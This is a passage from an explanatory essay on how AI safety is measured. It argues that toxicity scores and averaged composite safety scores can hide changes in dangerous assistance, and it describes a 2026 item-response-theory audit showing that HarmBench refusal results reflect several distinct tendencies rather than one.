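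There was also some evidence that the scores matched human judgement. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that people's pairwise judgements agreed with Perspective 88% of the time for 100 web documents and 80% of the time for 100 texts written by GPT-2. That is respectable for a measure of toxicity, but the agreement was lower on model-written text, which is what the benchmark is meant to test. The judgements also came from only three people, all of whom had helped build the benchmark.

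HELM gave a more specific defence in 2022. It chose Perspective over newer classifiers that might have been more accurate because other researchers had analysed Perspective at length and its limitations were well known. This is a sensible way to choose between two toxicity classifiers, but it gives no reason to treat toxicity as a measure of safety in general. HELM reported toxicity separately from bias and disinformation. The argument is also weaker than it looked at the time, because findings about one version of Perspective might not hold after Jigsaw retrained it.

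Many of the documents were open about their limits. *RealToxicityPrompts* warns that its measure may miss subtle bias and flag harmless text. Meta wrote that benchmarks can't fully show how a model affects people, which would require studying finished products in use. OpenAI reported its toxicity rates in the same document as its findings on weapons, phishing and disinformation. This was unusually frank for the field, since Yu and colleagues found that only about a third of benchmarks are explicit about their blind spots.

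Lower toxicity is also valuable. A chatbot with millions of users can insult many people, and the improvement OpenAI reported from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 presumably spared some of them.

This defence answers the charge that developers hid other dangers or believed that politeness was enough. It applies less well to how the scores were later used, because a percentage fits in a table or a sentence, and people who repeat it often leave out the pages of qualifications that came with it.

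### Composite safety scores

Toxicity results can also be averaged with results from other tests into a single safety score. The 2025 test suite aiXamine, for example, includes a Perspective-scored toxicity test among its more than 40 tests of safety and security. A reader who sees only a combined score can't tell which of its parts improved.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model four scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and weights them equally. (The numbers are invented.)

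| Score | Old model | Politer model | Politer and more dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low toxicity | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Low bias | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Privacy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Refusal to help with weapons | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The more polite model's average rises from 0.76 to 0.81, although it helps with weapons as often as the old model. In the last column, the weapons score falls by almost half, but the average does not show this drop because the gain in politeness offsets it.

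Developers also have an incentive to produce this pattern. When all scores are weighted equally, an improvement of 0.19 in any of them raises the average by the same amount, so a developer who wants a higher average will start with the score that is easiest to improve. For many models that was toxicity, which developers could lower by filtering or steering as well as by further training.

Giving the weapons score more weight in the average would help. But evaluators would then have to decide how much rudeness is as bad as one answer about weapons, and few have tried to justify a figure. Model rankings based on the average therefore usually depend on unjustified weights.

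A buyer choosing between dozens of models may reasonably want a single composite score to draw up a shortlist. It is a problem, though, to use that score to claim that a model is safer in a particular respect.

### The HELM Safety audit

In 2024, researchers at Stanford released HELM Safety, a suite of five datasets. Four consist of harmful requests and test whether models refuse them or answer harmlessly, and the fifth tests for social bias. The four come much closer to measuring dangerous assistance than a toxicity score does. But the suite still reports a single average, which could mislead in the same way as an average that includes toxicity.

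*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used results for 81 models to examine whether the four datasets measure one property, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Three of the datasets were too easy to help answer the question, because almost every model passed almost every item. Average pass rates on these datasets were between 92% and 94%. One of the three is SimpleSafetyTests, the set of 100 prompts on which Perspective had done badly as a judge. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, showed enough difference between models to study.

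HarmBench has 400 items, 398 of which the researchers could use. About half are direct requests for harmful help. A quarter embed such a request in a longer scenario, and the remaining quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers counted an answer as a pass only if two language-model judges both gave it a perfect safety score.

They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of each question together. In its basic form, the probability that model *i* passes item *j* is

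*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ))),

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse, *b*ⱼ is the difficulty of the item, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the item separates models that refuse often from those that don't. When *θ*ᵢ equals *b*ⱼ, the model has an even chance of passing.

If HarmBench measures one tendency, a single *θ* for each model should be enough to predict its results. If it measures several, predictions should improve when each model gets a separate *θ* for each kind of item. The researchers tested this in three steps:

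1. They hid a random fifth of the passes and failures.
2. They fitted both versions to the rest.
3. They compared how well each version predicted the hidden results, and repeated the whole procedure with five different random splits.

The version with three tendencies, one each for direct, embedded and copyright requests, did better every time. Its log-loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best version with a single tendency. This means it typically assigned a probability of roughly 77% to what actually happened, compared with 72% for the single-tendency version.

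Copyright accounts for much of the difference. The tendencies for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.785 with each other, but at only 0.451 and 0.603 with the copyright tendency. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text during training. A model that never learned a song can't recite it, even if it doesn't refuse. When the researchers removed the copyright items, two tendencies still predicted the results better than one, but by a much smaller margin.

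Suppose a new model passes 50 more of HarmBench's 100 copyright items than its predecessor, but 20 fewer of the 56 items on chemical and biological harm. It has gained 30 passes out of 398, so its HarmBench score rises by 7.5 percentage points. If HELM Safety's five datasets count equally and nothing else changes, the model's published overall score rises by 1.5 points, even though it has become considerably more likely to help with chemical and biological weapons.

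Some apparent differences between companies may also come from mixing different kinds of request. When the researchers matched models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their overall tendency to refuse, the two companies' models still passed 13 items at different rates. When they matched the models separately on direct, embedded and copyright requests, only one item still differed. This evidence is weak because the matching used the same items that the researchers were testing, and it could have hidden real differences.

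The audit has other limits. The 81 models were not a random sample, and models from the same company are not independent because they share much of their training. Language models judged all the answers. The researchers did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method, which might have produced a different pattern.

Reading refusal benchmarks as a measure of safety repeats part of the error. An average across them can rise for reasons that have little to do with dangerous help, as can an average that includes toxicity. The error is smaller because most HarmBench items are requests for something harmful, which a refusal withholds. But the audit's pass-or-fail results don't measure how much help a failed answer would give. A vague paragraph and expert advice can both count as failures on a weapons question.
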